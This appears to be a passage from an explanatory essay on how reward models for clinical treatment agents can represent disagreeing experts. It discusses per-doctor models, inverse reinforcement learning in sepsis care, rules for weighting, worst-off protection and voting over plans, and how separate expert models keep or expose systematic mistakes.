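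The clearest evidence that experts have stable habits comes from radiotherapy. After surgeons remove a cancerous prostate, a doctor outlines the area to irradiate, although no tumour is visible on the scan. In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) collected outlines for 373 patients of four doctors who used the same guideline. A program correctly identified the patient's doctor from the scan and outline 87% of the time. They then built a network with shared layers, one general output and one output per doctor. The doctor-specific outlines overlapped with the doctors' own 3.4% better on average than a general model's did.

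Those habits may not be entirely the doctors' own, because trainees usually drew the first outline, which the supervising doctor corrected and all the senior doctors reviewed. The differences remained after that review, so they are unlikely to be careless mistakes. The network also improved by 5% when the researchers adapted it to another hospital, but one doctor had drawn 67 of that hospital's 83 outlines, so the hospital's style was largely that doctor's style.

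### Inferring a reward from a doctor's own treatment

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In principle, a developer could infer one for each doctor from their decisions about past patients, without asking anyone for grades.

It is hard to infer a doctor's reward from their decisions because many rewards explain the same behaviour, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, whatever the doctor did was optimal. Researchers can estimate which rewards are more probable, but the estimate depends on what they assume about the doctor. Two doctors may also share a reward but act differently because one looks further ahead. One might hold back fluid to protect the lungs next week, while the other tries to restore blood pressure in the next hour. *Inverse Reinforcement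 Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies this situation.

Work on critical care has used the method for other purposes. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) splits sepsis treatment into stages and learns different decision patterns for different stages. It also lists earlier methods that group whole trajectories by the reward that best explains them. These groups don't necessarily separate one set of doctors from another, because the same doctor may pursue different goals for a young patient and a dying one.

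In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) pooled all the doctors' decisions instead of learning a reward for each doctor. They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and learned one reward for each condition. They then discarded the trajectories that departed furthest from that reward (half of all trajectories in their main results) and learned the reward again. If 40% of doctors followed a different school of thought, this step could remove nearly all their decisions and label them suboptimal. The method can find bad care only if most departures from the consensus are mistakes.

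### Whose reward should guide the agent?

Suppose the developer has accurate models of all five experts. The best plan still depends on how the agent uses them:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the fluids-first unit (Experts 1 to 3) | 8 | 4 | 6 | A |
| Follow the early-vasopressor unit (Experts 4 and 5) | 1 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Give the two schools equal weight | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | B |
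| Protect the worst-off expert (lowest mark) | 1 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Vote on whole plans (first choices) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |

Choosing the reward model by site keeps the agent consistent with the staff who will carry out its plan. It may also accommodate differences between hospitals that aren't just personal taste. *When Documents Disagree* (2026) compared answers based on the guidance of 23 transplant centres, and some centres consistently differed from their peers. But choosing by site also makes a patient's treatment depend on which hospital they are taken to. Balagopal and colleagues sensibly proposed adapting to doctors' styles only if patients' outcomes don't differ. If one style had led to better outcomes, they would have used it to improve the guidelines.

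They found no significant difference, but had only 212 patients for that comparison. If the patients were split equally among the four doctors, and cancer returned in 10% of one doctor's patients and 20% of another's, a study of that size would miss the difference more often than not.

Sometimes the treating doctor's standard becomes the target by default. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) rewards an agent according to how well its recommendation and reasoning match the plan the patient's oncologist documented, though the paper acknowledges that other plans may be defensible. If oncologists differ and the agent's input doesn't identify the treating oncologist, the agent will tend to learn the most common plan for each kind of patient.

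Patients have a strong claim to settle disputes about values, such as how much disability to risk for a better chance of survival. They are less able to choose between Expert 1's and Expert 4's readings of the evidence, and many patients with sepsis are too ill to be asked. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes systems in which one software agent represents the doctor's preferences and another the patient's, and the two exchange offers over cost, benefit and side effects. Such a system needs weights for both parties before it can start.

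Weighting lets the developer state explicitly how much each school counts. If the fluids-first school has weight w and the other has 1 − w, Plan A scores 1 + 7w, B scores 9 − 5w and C scores 5 + w. B scores highest when w is below two-thirds, and A scores highest when it is above. All three tie at exactly two-thirds, so no weighting makes C the sole winner.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer sets the weights by specifying who sits on a simulated jury, for example six members from each school, and the jury's verdict becomes the label. Jafari and colleagues recommend the approach for psychiatry and suggest that experts declare their clinical framework before they grade. For a specialized service such as a crisis hotline, they would give more weight to experts whose approach suits that service.

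Simulated experts also make it practical to vote on whole plans, because they can rank thousands of candidates that the real experts would never have time to read. In the example, A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, no matter how strongly Experts 4 and 5 object.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward for each hidden group and train a policy to maximise the expected reward of the group that does worst:

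maximise min_g E[r_g(τ)]

This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but the result depends on whether the developer averages over trajectories before or after taking the minimum. A policy that gave Plan A to five patients in 12 and Plan B to the other seven would have an expected reward of 5.67 for both schools. Always giving Plan C yields only 5 for the early-vasopressor school. The mixed policy therefore scores higher under this objective, although it gives some patients a plan that Experts 4 and 5 marked 1. To get Plan C, the developer has to take the lowest mark for each trajectory before averaging.

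Worst-off rules also work only if a 5 means the same to every expert. Suppose Experts 4 and 5 are 2 points more generous than the others. Subtracting 2 from their marks gives −1 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C. The lowest marks across all the experts are then −1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B wins. The grades don't show whether to make that correction. And if one expert gives every plan a 0, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

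Comparisons don't solve this. A model assigns a larger reward gap to an expert who nearly always chooses the same plan than to one who wavers, but the first expert may just be more consistent. It can help to give experts shared anchors, such as a clearly lethal plan that they all score 0 and an excellent plan that they all score 10, but these fix only the ends of the scale. Voting on plans avoids the problem by using only each expert's ranking.

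### Changing experts halfway through

A system might follow whichever expert seems most relevant at each step. Suppose treatment has two steps, and Plan A gives fluids at both while Plan B gives a vasopressor at both. Every expert marks starting with fluids and then switching to a vasopressor as a 2. Experts 1 to 3 think this stops the fluids too early, and Experts 4 and 5 think it starts the vasopressor too late.

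At the first step, the agent follows Expert 1 and begins fluids, expecting to complete Plan A for a score of 8. At the second step, it follows Expert 4, who gives 1 for continuing with fluids and 2 for switching, so it switches. Each decision was the best available according to the expert the agent was following. But all five experts give the result a 2 and would have preferred Plan B, which Experts 1 to 3 score at 4 and Experts 4 and 5 score at 9.

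The simplest safeguard is to choose one reward model when treatment begins and keep it throughout. New facts about the patient should still change the plan, because the chosen expert would respond to them too. When a hospital hands a patient to a new doctor, that doctor can learn the previous doctor's plan and finish it. An agent that switches rewards needs the same information and a penalty for abandoning a course of treatment. Jafari and colleagues consider a related idea, general chatbots that change clinical framework as a conversation reveals more about the user, but leave it as an open problem.

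### When separate models are worth the cost

Telling a reward model who the grader is helps only if the grader's identity helps predict the grade. In the earlier invented example, cases accounted for 40% of the variance in single grades, graders' strictness for 10%, their stable reactions to particular cases for 30% and occasion noise for 20%. A perfect shared model could explain 40% of that variance, while a perfect per-expert model could explain 80%, which is all but the occasion noise.

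Separate reward models should work best when experts differ by large, stable amounts, as the three psychiatrists do. Always predicting a 2 for Psychiatrist C's boundaries marks would be right 92% of the time, while the panel's average is more than a point too high. HealthBench looks much less promising because Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variance in its grades to the doctor, though doctors' stable reactions to particular cases could add to that. If little of the variance depends on who is grading or how they react to particular cases, separate outputs for each expert will mostly fit noise.

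A developer can test whether separate models are worthwhile before paying for a full set of grades. The shared, group and per-expert models should each predict grades left out of their training, and a control version should be trained with the experts' names shuffled. If using the real names doesn't improve the predictions, the developer has no reason to keep separate models.

Better predictions may still not change what the agent does. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, policies trained with different rewards for treating low blood pressure gave largely similar recommendations. The researchers formulated those rewards themselves rather than drawing them from rival schools, but the same comparison would work for experts. Training one policy per school and listing the patients for whom the policies differ would show where the choice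 of expert matters.

### Preserving mistakes along with principles

One objection is that an accurate model of an expert will reproduce the expert's mistakes. Random slips are less of a problem, because a model can't predict them and they largely cancel out over many grades. When Guan and colleagues replaced half the labels in a set of handwritten digits with random wrong ones, a network's test error rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%.

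A reward model does retain its expert's systematic mistakes. If Expert 2 always misreads one drug's units, the model will learn that habit just as it learns a principle. Averaging would reduce the mistake to a fifth of the final grade, whereas an agent that followed Expert 2 alone would get all of it. Opinions can also go out of date. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes how the medical understanding behind liver allocation has changed repeatedly over decades, and a model trained on old grades will keep applying the old priorities.

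But separate outputs make such mistakes easier to find. A developer can list the cases where Expert 2's output differs most from the others and ask the expert about them. Expert 2 will probably withdraw the grades after seeing the correct units, while Expert 4 will defend the early vasopressor. An average gives the developer no separate pattern to ask about.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose to separate competence from preference within the model. They study clinicians who override an AI system's advice. One of their examples is a nurse practitioner who accepts the evidence for a heart-failure drug but refers the patient to a cardiologist because he has never started anyone on it. If a is the clinician's choice and b is the recommendation, their formula is

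P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ)(R(a) − R(b)))).

R is the value of each action, and κ is the clinician's skill with that kind of treatment. β grows with κ, so a less skilled clinician's choice counts as weaker evidence about which action is better. The argument for this adjustment is that without it, a system might stop recommending a good drug because 35 of 50 doctors lacked the confidence to prescribe it.

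This proposal comes from a company that has yet to report its validation results. Like other reliability weights, it has to infer skill from behaviour, so it could mistake a doctor who rejects the drug on principle for one who doesn't know how to use it. The formula also assigns all clinicians the same underlying reward, so a skilled minority would still need a separate correction.

The developer can keep a list of actions that the whole panel considers dangerous and block them whichever expert the agent follows. Expert 2's misreading of the units would then do less harm, and Experts 1 and 4 could keep their different plans.
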